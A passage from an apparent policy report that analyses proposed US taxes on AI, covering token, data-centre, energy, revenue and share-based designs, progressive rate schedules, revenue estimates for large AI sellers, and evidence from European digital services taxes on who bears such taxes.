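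Whether the tax would cover free use depends on its wording. Casar's office describes a tax on tokens that companies sell. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from the legislation-tracking site PRIA, refers to tokens processed, which would include those a free chatbot produces.

In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the double test would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token. A tax of a fixed amount per token would be seriously vulnerable to this, because developers decide how their models divide text into tokens. A developer that made each token twice as long would halve its tax bill. A tax on the tokens' value is less vulnerable, since each longer token would be worth more. But a firm could stop pricing by the token and charge by subscription or finished task, and the Treasury would then have to estimate what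 the tokens were worth. The Treasury could not apply one market price to all tokens, because prices differ greatly between small and large models.

AI usage should be easy to measure. Casar pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies already track it to bill their largest customers. *Token Taxes*, a research paper, also argues that governments could enforce usage charges through existing ways of tracking large-scale computing.

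Taxing tokens would solve part of the problem with the cloud company. The company may not price its assistant separately, but it knows how many tokens the assistant processed. If those tokens were worth $2 billion at the prices it charges other customers for model access, the tax would be at least $40 million.

Casar's bill is also the only one of these written to tax the retailer's use of a free model. A company that deploys an open-weight model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That condition could cause disputes if, for example, the retailer dismisses nobody but stops replacing call-centre staff who leave, and says the model is handling extra demand. Tax inspectors would have to decide why the payroll shrank, and AI layoffs are hard to count because they raise the same question of motive. A simpler rule would charge every company that ran more than a set amount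 of AI, whatever happened to its staff, which is the basis on which sellers of AI already pay.

### How Casar's rates rise with unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Both rates rise above that level. PRIA identifies the measure as U-4, an official rate that also counts discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. U-4 is usually 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points above the headline rate, so the starting rates would apply now.

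Neither Osmonbekov nor PRIA gives the formulas for the increases. If, for example, each percentage point of U-4 above 5% added one point to the revenue rate, a U-4 of 7% would raise the model seller's rate from 3% to 5% and its tax from $300 million to $500 million.

U-4 is a better measure for this purpose than the one in Schatz's trigger because it counts some people who have given up looking for work. Like that trigger, though, it would respond to a recession whatever the cause. Under PRIA, the Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies, so a severe slump might both raise the rate and provide grounds for suspending the tax.

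### Data centres and electricity

Wyden's tax would fall on a data centre's operator, normally the party that runs the site and can sell its services. A company that sells AI models would owe nothing directly if it rented its computing power, while the cloud company it rented from would owe tax on its data centres, including the parts that store email and host ordinary websites. This base is too broad for a tax on AI, although it suits Wyden's other aim of making operators pay for the strain their data centres put on power, water and land.

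The white paper proposes a useful way to tax firms that sell computing to themselves. For the largest operators, the government would calculate minimum receipts from the yearly running costs, a profit margin and part of the cost of the buildings and equipment. The operator would pay tax on that minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

In an invented example, one of the cloud company's data centres records $500 million in outside sales. If the formula counts $2 billion of equipment costs and $1 billion of running costs, then adds 20%, the taxable figure is $3.6 billion. The white paper suggests applying this formula to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to any site that sells over half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centres.

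Older equipment gets more generous treatment. A site with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax, though the largest companies would not get this relief.

The retailer is a borderline case, because the white paper exempts small IT departments that a business owns to serve its own workforce, but the retailer's model serves shoppers. Even without the exemption, the retailer would owe nothing, because its servers have no receipts and it is too small for the minimum. The foreign developer would not be taxed for now, because the white paper leaves data centres abroad for further consideration. It does cover data centres in space, and if the operator claimed to be outside the country, US customers would withhold the tax from their payments.

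Warner chose to deny AI data centres a tax break called bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable income in the first year instead of spreading it over the equipment's life. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would do this for five years and send the extra revenue to a fund for workers. One of its stated purposes is to avoid taxing AI use directly. Warner put the same change into a second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would also make operators report their electricity and water use.

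This raises money mostly by collecting taxes sooner. Suppose the cloud company buys $10 billion of servers every year and, without the break, deducts the cost in five equal parts. At the 21% corporate rate, it would pay $1.68 billion more in the first year, $1.26 billion more in the second and nothing more by the fifth, for a total of $4.2 billion. Once the provision expired, the company would still have $20 billion of costs left to deduct, which would reduce its later taxes by the same $4.2 billion. Growing investment would keep the extra revenue coming for longer, but Warner's base is a poor source of permanent funding.

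The bill also covers small facilities. A building dedicated to computing qualifies with only one graphics chip if at least 20% of the building is used for AI. A retailer's server building could meet this test. The bill does not define the 20%, which could refer to floor space, electricity or computing time.

Electricity is easier to measure, because every site has a meter. Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* reports that Warren would scale her tax so that the largest operators paid most. Salinas's flat tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a constantly running 1-gigawatt site $87.6 million a year. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion annually, Thomson Reuters reported. That implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of US data centre use in 2023, so the projection probably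 leaves out later growth.

An electricity meter measures total use, so an energy tax could not separate AI from film streaming. The tax would also shrink relative to the work AI does as chips become more efficient. The cloud company would pay the tax on its own sites, while the model seller would pay only through its suppliers. The retailer would probably use less than 1 megawatt, and the foreign developer uses no US electricity. Energy taxes make more sense as payment for local costs. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes a state law based on that reasoning. The law keeps Virginia's tax incentives for building data centres but adds a surtax on the electricity they use. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's receipts tax and asked his staff to consider an energy tax alongside it.

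### The largest technology companies

Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would combine taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage "based on generated data", and AI firms' excess profits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

Taxing advertising gives the fund income that does not depend on AI companies making money, but it has little to do with who is replacing workers. A social network would pay the advertising tax even if it sold no AI, and a company that sells AI models but carries no advertising would not.

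If the usage tax measured "generated data" by the size of the output, a short AI video would incur far more tax than a legal memo, because a video file is thousands of times larger. Yet the memo is more likely to replace an office worker's labour. Counting tokens instead would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. An excess profits tax would require a definition of normal profit, and a company that sells AI models but is losing money would owe nothing.

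The cloud company would presumably face all three taxes. The retailer might sell advertising on its website, but would pay only if the bill counted it among the largest technology companies. The foreign developer's tax liability also depends on how the bill defines that group.

### Company shares

Under the bill from Sanders's office, an AI company would pay the tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. The bill would also tax shares that the company issues later, including those it gives to employees, although Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it a one-time tax.

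Besides AI developers, the bill's list of AI businesses includes data centres, chips and networking equipment for AI, and robots that use AI for commercial work. The bill covers a firm's AI services only if they involve a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that threshold each year as training methods improved.

The model seller would clearly owe the tax. The cloud company would first have to split off its AI business, and the two companies could not then share directors, joint ventures or financing. Existing companies would have 90 days from enactment to separate, which is very little time to divide data centres that run both AI and ordinary software. The retailer has no AI receipts and would owe nothing. The foreign developer has more than $200 million of receipts, and the bill's definition is not limited to US companies. But the Treasury would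 struggle to make the developer issue shares if it had no American assets.

Shares are also an awkward way to fund monthly payments to displaced workers. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, but not if that required selling shares. If the government's half of the model seller were worth $100 billion, Congress could authorise $5 billion a year, but the fund would have no cash from that holding until the company paid a dividend.

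### Defining an AI company

If Schatz's bill taxed everything an AI company earned, a group just above the threshold would suddenly owe tax on its unrelated products too. Taxing only receipts from AI would avoid that jump in tax but would require a narrow definition of AI. Warner's workforce bill uses the definition in existing federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That broad definition is harmless in a bill about data centres, but in a revenue tax it could cover a bank's fraud filter and a streaming service's film suggestions.

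Casar's focus on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which firms build other products, is closer to what Schatz appears to want. But the word "modify" might make the retailer a taxable developer if it adjusted its downloaded model to recognise product names. Sanders's computing threshold would exempt many small developers, but it would also exempt a smaller model that did the same office work.

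A bill might therefore tax, for example, payments from US customers for access to a foundation model, or for a service that such a model mainly performs. It would still need a test for "mainly". Any revenue threshold should count companies under common control together, as Sanders's bill does. Otherwise a group could stay below the threshold by dividing its sales among subsidiaries.

### AI inside a larger product

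The simplest way to tax the cloud company is to base the tax on the price it charges for its AI assistant. If it sells office software for $22 a month without AI and $30 with it, the AI portion is $8. But the company could withdraw the cheaper plan, leaving no price to compare. It could also shrink the taxed portion by listing the software at $29 and the AI at $1.

One option is to tax the whole subscription unless the company can show how much of it pays for AI. The federal Mobile Telecommunications Sourcing Act of 2000 similarly lets states tax a combined phone charge in full unless the provider's ordinary books identify the exempt part. This approach gives companies a strong reason to keep records, but it could overtax a small firm that added a minor AI feature and had no system for separating its value.

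Another option is to set a minimum, using Casar's token values or Wyden's cost-based formula. Token values reflect what customers use, while costs are easier to audit. Both need valuation rules and specialist staff at the Internal Revenue Service, and large companies would contest the results. The minimum should probably apply only to the biggest sellers.

Sanders's separation rule would deal with bundling by making the AI business a separate company, so the office software firm would have to buy the assistant from it at a real price. But splitting up a company is a drastic way to find out how much revenue to tax.

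### When one firm resells another's model

Many AI products contain another company's model. Suppose a model seller charges a software firm $100 million for access, and the software firm uses the model in a legal research tool that it sells to lawyers for a total of $160 million. Under a flat 3% tax on sales, the model seller would owe $3 million and the software firm $4.8 million. The total of $7.8 million is 4.9% of what the lawyers paid. A single company that built the model and sold the tool would owe only $4.8 million.

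A revenue tax without a resale rule would favour the largest, most integrated companies. PRIA's summary of Casar's bill lists no credit for tax an earlier seller has already paid.

Schatz could tax only the first sale of model access. Few companies would have to file, but the extra $60 million of value in the legal tool would go untaxed. The integrated company would also have to invent an internal price, which brings back the bundling problem. Or he could tax only the final sale, as state sales taxes do, and let resellers buy tax-free with a certificate. That would tax the full price, but the government would have to register many small software firms and check their certificates.

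A credit is the most accurate remedy. The software firm would subtract the model seller's $3 million tax from its own $4.8 million and pay $1.8 million, so together the two firms would pay the same as the integrated company. Value-added taxes, which most other rich countries charge on goods and services, work this way.

Progressive rates complicate the credit. At a 1% rate, the smaller software firm would owe $1.6 million and hold a $3 million credit. The bill would have to specify whether the government refunds the difference. Refunds would preserve the lower rate for small firms but attract fraudulent claims. Without refunds, the small firm's product would still bear the large firm's rate.

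### Reaching sellers abroad

The tax should depend on where the customer is, so that it reaches the foreign developer. A tax based on the location of the seller or its servers would miss the developer's $300 million and give other companies a reason to move. It might also tax American firms on their sales in Europe, where foreign competitors would owe nothing.

Britain's digital services tax charges 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, wherever the company is based. The US government has threatened tariffs over such taxes, which it says single out American firms. A US tax on foreign AI sellers could draw the same complaint, though it would be easier to defend if domestic sellers faced identical rates and thresholds.

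Foreign companies with US offices or bank accounts would be relatively easy to pursue. For others, the law could make American business customers withhold the tax from their payments. The United States already does something similar with its excise tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers, which the person paying the premium usually sends in. Wyden's white paper proposes withholding for data centres in space. Withholding would mean more paperwork for customers, and it works badly for individuals paying $20 a month by card.

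Sanders's bill has two provisions that Schatz could adapt. The first would require businesses to report AI purchases above an inflation-adjusted amount, currently about $32 million a year, and name the seller. The government could compare these reports with sellers' tax returns. The second would continue to treat a US AI company as American after a foreign takeover in some cases, such as when its former shareholders owned more than half of the new company. Groups with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt from this rule.

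None of these rules would tax the free download. The US could tax a host that sells access to the model, but when the retailer runs the model privately, there is no sale to tax. Only a tax on use, such as Casar's rule for deployers, would apply to the retailer's private use.

### The case for and against revenue

Revenue has practical advantages over the other bases. Companies already record and audit it, and taxing it raises money every year, even from firms that have not yet made a profit. A revenue tax covers AI that runs on rented or foreign servers, which a data centre tax can miss. Firms can also change how they price their products without changing what they owe, at least when they sell AI on its own.

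The Tax Foundation prefers to tax the resulting profits, Thomson Reuters reported, partly because that would treat AI like other business activity. Casar replied, in the TaxProf Blog extract, that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. He wants a tax base that grows as AI causes unemployment. Revenue meets that aim better than profits do, but imperfectly, because revenue from a chatbot that helps a nurse counts the same as revenue from one that replaces a clerk.

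Falling prices are a more serious problem. If the price of AI work fell by 80% and customers used four times as much of it, revenue would drop by a fifth while AI did far more of the economy's work. Market values for tokens would fall too, so Casar's backstop would not help much. A 3% tax would have to rise to 3.75% to bring in the same amount. A rate tied to unemployment could rise to make up the difference, but only if the unemployment measure reflected the job losses.

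Revenue is still the best starting point for Schatz's purpose if the bill taxes receipts from AI services sold to US customers, gives resellers a credit, and uses token values to set a minimum for large firms that bundle AI with other products. A retailer that runs its own AI would not be taxed. Taxing in-house use from the start would require measuring AI use at thousands of companies that don't sell AI. Schatz could instead start by requiring the largest in-house users to report their use, then extend the tax if the reports showed that firms were bringing AI in-house to avoid it.

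## Setting the rates and estimating the revenue

Schatz's office told Axios that the tax would be progressive and non-deductible, but gave no rates. A drafter has to choose how much revenue to exempt, how fast the rate should rise and what the top rate should be. At the illustrative rates below, the tax would raise roughly $2 billion to $8 billion a year, depending mostly on which companies' revenue it covers.

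### A worked example

Suppose a company owed nothing on its first $1 billion of yearly AI revenue, 2% on revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 5% on everything above that. These rates are invented. A company with $30 billion of AI revenue would owe $1.18 billion:

| Slice of revenue | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $9 billion | 2% | $180 million |
| Remaining $20 billion | 5% | $1 billion |
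| All $30 billion | 3.9% overall | $1.18 billion |

At a 10% profit margin, the company would make $3 billion before the tax, and the tax would take 39% of that. At a 20% margin, the tax would take about 20% of the profit. A company that lost money on the same sales would still owe $1.18 billion.

Each rate should apply only to revenue above its threshold. If crossing $10 billion made all of a company's revenue taxable at 5%, a company with exactly $10 billion would owe $200 million at the 2% rate, while one with $10.1 billion would owe $505 million. The extra $100 million of sales would add $305 million in tax, so the company would be better off without them. If the 5% rate applied only to revenue above $10 billion, the same sales would add $5 million in tax.

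Casar's bill starts with a flat 3% rate on revenue. Companies with less than $16 billion of AI revenue would pay less under the invented schedule than at that rate, and larger ones would pay more.

### The drug-maker fee and the buyback tax

US law already contains a progressive charge on sales. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, imposes a yearly fee on companies that make or import branded drugs, based on their sales to government programmes such as Medicare. The fee counts a rising share of those sales, according to the IRS's *Annual fee on branded prescription drug manufacturers and importers*, a guide from the Internal Revenue Service:

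| Slice of yearly sales | Share that counts |
|---|---|
| First $5 million | 0% |
| $5 million to $125 million | 10% |
| $125 million to $225 million | 40% |
| $225 million to $400 million | 75% |
| Above $400 million | 100% |

In the agency's example, $22 million of a company's $150 million in sales counts. The agency then divides a fixed total, $2.8 billion a year since 2019, among the companies in proportion to their counted sales. If the industry's counted sales came to $100 billion (an invented figure), companies would pay 2.8 cents per counted dollar. The company with $150 million in sales would pay about $616,000, or 0.4% of its sales, while a company with $10 billion in sales would pay $274 million, or 2.7%.

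The branded prescription drug fee is not deductible, as the accounting magazine *The Tax Adviser* notes. It affects roughly 300 companies, according to the IRS's *Statutory Updates to Branded Prescription Drug Fee Regulations* (2026).

A fixed total would give Schatz's retraining programme a predictable income, but it would not grow as AI took over more work unless Congress kept raising it. The drug fee is also based on sales from two years earlier, with a correction the following year. That delay is tolerable for an established industry, but an AI company that had grown tenfold could keep paying a small company's share until the correction.

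Schatz's tax would also be harder to collect than the fee on drug companies. Medicare and the other programmes report drug sales to the tax agency, so drug companies do not file a return for the fee. No government body holds similar records of AI sales to private customers, so the tax would have to rely on companies' returns and on audits.

The other precedent is the tax on share buybacks, which Congress passed in August 2022. A public company owes 1% of the market value of the shares it repurchases, after some reductions, according to Cooley's *IRS Finalizes Regulations on Stock Buyback Excise Tax* (2025). The rate is flat, so the tax is not a model for a progressive schedule, but Congress also denied the deduction for it, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

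It also shows the risk of loose definitions. The Treasury did not issue final rules until November 2025, more than three years after the law passed. Those rules exempted many transactions that the Treasury's 2024 proposal would have taxed, and some companies that had already paid may be able to claim refunds. If Schatz's bill left the Treasury to decide what counts as AI revenue, the retraining programme might have to return money it had already spent.

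### What non-deductibility adds

A deduction would save the profitable company in the worked example 21% of $1.18 billion, or about $0.25 billion, reducing the net cost of the tax from $1.18 billion to $0.93 billion.

| Company with $30 billion of revenue | Deductible | Non-deductible |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before both taxes | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Excise tax | $1.18 billion | $1.18 billion |
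| Corporate income tax | $0.38 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Profit left | $1.44 billion | $1.19 billion |

A deductible tax would have to be about 27% higher, at $1.49 billion, to cost this company as much. For profitable companies, denying the deduction therefore works like a higher rate.

A loss-making company would pay $1.18 billion in the first year under either rule, and could use a deduction only against later profits. If it had to wait five years for the $0.25 billion saving, and could earn 8% a year on other investments, the saving would be worth about $0.17 billion today. If the company never made a profit, the deduction would be worth nothing.

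### What the largest AI sellers would owe

The estimate is easiest for OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI is almost all they sell. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026).

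Both companies also publicise or leak a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

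The table applies the invented schedule to these figures. The first row assumes that the tax covers only US customers and that they provide half of each company's revenue. That share is also invented.

| Yearly revenue used | OpenAI owes | Anthropic owes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of third-quarter pace ($20 billion and $33.6 billion) | $0.68 billion | $1.36 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Third-quarter pace ($40 billion and $67.2 billion) | $1.68 billion | $3.04 billion | $4.72 billion |
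| Latest run rates ($50 billion and $81 billion) | $2.18 billion | $3.73 billion | $5.91 billion |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon would add to this, but they sell much of their AI inside cloud and software contracts, so their taxable revenue would depend on how the bill treats bundles. If each had $20 billion of taxable AI revenue, together they would owe another $2.04 billion, bringing the highest total to about $8 billion. A credit for tax already paid on models they resell would reduce that. The tax on actual 2026 revenue would also be lower than estimates based on run rates, because both OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller at the start of the year.

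Even $5.9 billion would be small for a federal tax. Federal excise taxes together raised $106 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that the corporate income tax will raise $404 billion in 2026.

The invented tax would be a large charge for some of the companies, however. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to a headline on the page of 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). It told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would owe about $760 million a quarter in tax, which would more than double its operating loss.

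OpenAI's operating loss was far larger, at about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The tax would add about $420 million a quarter to that loss, or 4%. Taxable income follows different rules from reported profit, but companies in this position probably owe little income tax for a deduction to reduce. Non-deductibility would therefore make little immediate difference to the two companies likely to pay most of the tax.

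The schedule would also be less progressive among these companies than it looks. About 95% of Anthropic's $3.73 billion would come from the top slice, and its overall rate would be 4.6%, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI. If Schatz wants the very largest sellers to pay a clearly higher share, the bill needs another threshold at perhaps $50 billion and a rule for raising the thresholds as the industry grows.

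### How the yield could change

The next table starts from the latest run rates, which total $131 billion, and changes both companies' revenue by the same proportion. The price row uses the earlier example, in which prices fall 80% and use rises fourfold.

| Illustration | Combined revenue | Tax | Change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest run rates | $131 billion | $5.91 billion | |
| Revenue doubles | $262 billion | $12.46 billion | +111% |
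| Prices fall faster than use grows | $104.8 billion | $4.60 billion | −22% |
| A downturn cuts revenue by 40% | $78.6 billion | $3.29 billion | −44% |

A company's tax rises or falls by a slightly larger percentage than its revenue because the lower rates on the first $10 billion save it a fixed amount, even as it grows or shrinks.

Past revenue growth was much faster than in any of these examples. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier, and OpenAI's had almost tripled, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The invented schedule would have raised just under $0.5 billion a year at the two companies' revenue pace in the third quarter of 2025, and $4.7 billion a year at their pace in the third quarter of 2026.

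Budgeting for more years like that would be rash. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth might slow sharply, Ehsan reported. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October or November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. If Congress had expected OpenAI to earn $62.5 billion in a year and the company earned $50 billion, it would owe $2.18 billion in tax instead of $2.81 billion.

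The effect of price cuts is harder to judge. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, yet its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, helped by new models and AI agents. Customers evidently bought enough extra AI to outweigh the lower prices. That may not last once most companies have automated the tasks easiest to hand over to AI.

A fall in AI companies' share prices could reduce receipts from a tax on their revenue only indirectly, since many start-ups buy AI with investors' money and would cut back if investors stopped funding them. An ordinary recession would be worse for Schatz's plan, because more displaced workers would need help as receipts fell. If AI were causing the layoffs, receipts would be more likely to rise along with the need for help.

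### How congressional estimators would count it

The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose nonpartisan staff serve both chambers, would produce the official estimate of how much the bill would add over ten years to the receipts expected under current law. The staff allow for tax avoidance and changes in what people buy, but normally assume that a bill doesn't change the overall size of the economy. Budget rules require a single figure for each year instead of a range, according to an overview by the committee.

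A single revenue estimate would obscure much of the uncertainty, because CBO usually projects excise receipts from how past collections have moved with the economy, and an AI tax has no such history.

Estimators then reduce the gross yield of an excise tax by about a quarter. Paying the tax leaves a company less money for profits and wages, so the government collects less income and payroll tax. If customers pay through higher prices, they have less to spend elsewhere, and other businesses' profits and wages fall instead. CBO explains that, under this convention, $100 billion of gross receipts becomes $75 billion. The $5.91 billion from the latest run rates would become $4.43 billion.

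The exact reduction varies with tax rates. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Income and Payroll Tax Offsets to Changes in Excise Tax Revenues* (2023) gives 24.2% for 2025 and 26.6% for 2026. The 2026 figure is higher because the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire, but Congress extended most of them in 2025, so the lower figure is probably closer.

The standard reduction may be too large for Schatz's tax. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Describes How It Estimates Excise Tax Revenue Effects* (2011) explains that the method assumes companies deduct the excise tax as a business cost. Without the deduction, a company that absorbed the tax would have the same taxable profit as before. If it raised prices instead, its taxable profit would rise while other businesses' profits fell. In both cases, the government would lose less income tax than the method assumes, so the net yield would probably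 be between $4.43 billion and $5.91 billion.

The reduction also depends on how the government uses the money. According to the 2011 paper, no reduction should apply if the government pays all the receipts back to individuals as taxable income. Wages in subsidised public jobs would be taxable, but health benefits probably would not.

Despite the reduction, Congress could put all $5.91 billion into a dedicated fund for the retraining programme, as it does with most excise taxes. But if the net yield were $4.43 billion and the fund spent everything it received, the deficit would grow by about $1.5 billion a year.

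Any member of Congress can ask the Joint Committee for an estimate, and the staff normally send it only to that member, so Schatz may already have an estimate he has not released.

### Signs of a badly set schedule

A company could cut its tax by splitting up. Three companies with $10 billion of revenue each would owe $540 million under the invented schedule, less than half of what one company with $30 billion would owe. Thirty companies with $1 billion each would owe nothing. The drug-maker fee, like Sanders's bill, prevents this by treating companies under common control as one. It also makes each of them liable for the whole group's fee. Schatz could copy both rules. They would not cover a company that sold a division to independent owners, so a wave of such sales soon after enactment would suggest that the top rate started too low or rose too steeply.

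Another warning sign is bunching, when unusually many companies report revenue just below a threshold. Small British businesses do this around the £90,000 limit for value-added tax, because crossing it makes all their taxable sales subject to the tax. Rates that apply only to the revenue within each bracket should cause much less bunching. A company that makes 10% on an extra sale still keeps 5% after paying the top rate, but a reseller with a 4% margin would lose money on the sale and might stop selling or raise its prices. Companies near a threshold could also delay December invoices until January. Averaging revenue over two or three years would make that less worthwhile.

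Unstable receipts would be the most serious problem for a programme that pays people's living costs. Almost all the money might come from two companies, and workers halfway through a course would still need their stipends if one of them had a bad year. Congress could set aside part of the receipts in good years. If the tax raised $5.9 billion and the programme spent $4.5 billion, the remaining $1.4 billion would cover the shortfall of about $1.2 billion from one year of the 40% fall in revenue shown above. A longer slump would require money from general funds or cuts to the programme.

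## Who would bear the tax and whether it would slow automation

AI companies would send Schatz's tax to the Treasury, but their customers would probably pay much of it through higher prices. At rates of a few per cent, those price rises would be too small to stop most firms from replacing workers with AI. The tax is therefore better suited to raising money than to slowing automation.

### How the cost divides

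Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services and owes 5% of that in tax, leaving it $95. If it raises its prices, its customers bear part of the tax. If it negotiates cheaper computing or pays its engineers less, its suppliers or staff bear part of it. Its shareholders bear whatever the company cannot recover, through a lower profit or a larger loss. This split is the tax's incidence.

How the tax is split between sellers and customers depends mainly on who has alternatives. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one AI model has few, while a student can easily move to a free chatbot. In a simple competitive market, customers bear a share equal to S ÷ (S + D), where S is the percentage by which sellers would cut supply if they received 1% less, and D is the percentage by which customers would cut purchases if they paid 1% more. Customers bear three-quarters of the tax if S is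 3 and D is 1, and a quarter if those values are reversed.

Competition also affects who bears the tax, as Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025) explain in *Navigating the Amazon*, a study of digital services taxes. Firms in a highly competitive market charge little more than their costs, so they have to pass the whole tax on to customers. A firm with no rivals may absorb some of it, because raising its price would reduce sales. The table shows three invented markets with a 5% tax on revenue. In the two with a single seller, demand falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at $100.

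| Invented market | Price before tax | Price after tax | Customers' share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sellers, each customer costs $60 to serve | $60 | $63.16 | 100% |
| One seller, each customer costs $20 to serve | $60 | $60.53 | 17% |
| One seller, an extra customer costs nothing | $50 | $50 | 0% |

EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* argues that digital companies with very low running costs may bear such taxes themselves, as the last row illustrates. If serving an extra customer costs nothing, the most profitable price is the same with or without the tax. But AI companies need computing power for every answer, so they probably fall between the first two rows.

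Schatz's progressive rates would limit price rises. A large company that charged 5% more would lose business to small sellers below the tax threshold and to open-weight models that customers run themselves. Its shareholders would then bear more of the tax, though each lost sale would shrink the tax base. Chip suppliers would probably bear little of the tax as long as chips were scarce, because they could sell to other buyers.

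OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, might absorb the tax for a while to keep their customers. Their investors would pay it in the meantime and would eventually expect the companies to raise prices.

### The British and French digital services taxes

Several European countries already tax the revenue of large digital companies. Britain's 2% tax took effect in April 2020. It applies to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, including over £25 million from British users. France passed a 3% tax in July 2019, suspended it during international talks and began collecting it in December 2020. It covers online advertising, sales of user data and marketplace fees, and its revenue thresholds are €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

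The British tax raised £380 million in 2021–22, compared with an original forecast of £275 million, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). In 2025–26 it raised £944 million (Bloomberg Tax, *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes*, 2026) from only 32 companies (Bloomberg Tax, *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises*, 2026). The technology lobby group CCIA (2026) says France's tax raised $866 million in 2024. That figure is uncertain because CCIA also says Britain raised nearly 10% more, which is true only if a pound is counted as a dollar.

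Companies soon announced they would pass on the cost of digital services taxes. The Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?* reports that Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2% from September 2020, a year after a similar increase in France. Google added 2% to the price of advertisements in Britain and 5% in Austria and Turkey, PYMNTS reported. Amazon said it expected many small French businesses to pass the higher fees on to shoppers, according to Tax Notes.

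Companies sometimes raise fees anyway, so the taxes may not have caused all of the announced increases. To test this, Langenmayr and Muddasani compared Amazon's storage and delivery fees between December 2017 and February 2022 in Britain, France, Italy and Spain, which introduced taxes during that period, and Germany, which did not. In the 2025 version of the study, Amazon raised its fees by about half the tax on average. It passed on the full tax in France and Spain and more than the full tax in Britain, but the rise in Italy was too small to be statistically clear. In a newer version, they put the increase at roughly the full tax in most countries.

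The study also compared the prices of identical products sold by independent sellers, whose fees to Amazon are subject to the tax, and by Amazon itself, whose direct sales are exempt. The independent sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6%. Shoppers in France, Spain and Britain paid an extra 1.1 to 2.7 euros or pounds for every euro or pound of tax Amazon owed.

The upper end of that range probably includes more than the tax, since Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that rounding and changes to other fees contributed. Their check on books supports the general finding, though, because French and Spanish law fixes the price of new books and they found no rise in book prices there.

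*Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) examined two other Amazon fee increases and found that sellers passed only about 45% on to shoppers. The two studies differ on how much of a higher fee shoppers pay, but if Amazon raises its fees to cover a tax, sellers or shoppers pay the tax instead of Amazon.

AI companies may find it harder to pass the tax on to customers. Independent sellers have few other ways to reach as many shoppers as they do through Amazon, whereas many AI customers can switch to a competing model. However, companies can deduct the British tax from their taxable profits but could not deduct Schatz's, so a profitable AI company would have a larger cost to recover.

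The British tax also has an alternative calculation for services with profit margins below 2.5%, to avoid making them uneconomic. Similar relief in Schatz's bill could exempt OpenAI and Anthropic while they were losing money, which would eliminate most of the tax's revenue.

There is no obvious sign that the tax shrank the British market. The share of people using online marketplaces rose from 81% in 2019 to 90% in 2024, and annual spending on online advertising passed £35 billion. The UK government accepts that this growth is not conclusive evidence about the tax's effects. The pandemic pushed people online in the same period and could easily have hidden a small effect.

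### The clerk and the nurse

Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 a year for an AI tool that does the work of a claims clerk paid $50,000. A hospital pays the same price for a tool that uses the same model to draft nurses' notes and saves $10,300 a year in overtime. If the seller passes on all of a 5% tax, the price of each tool rises by about $530.

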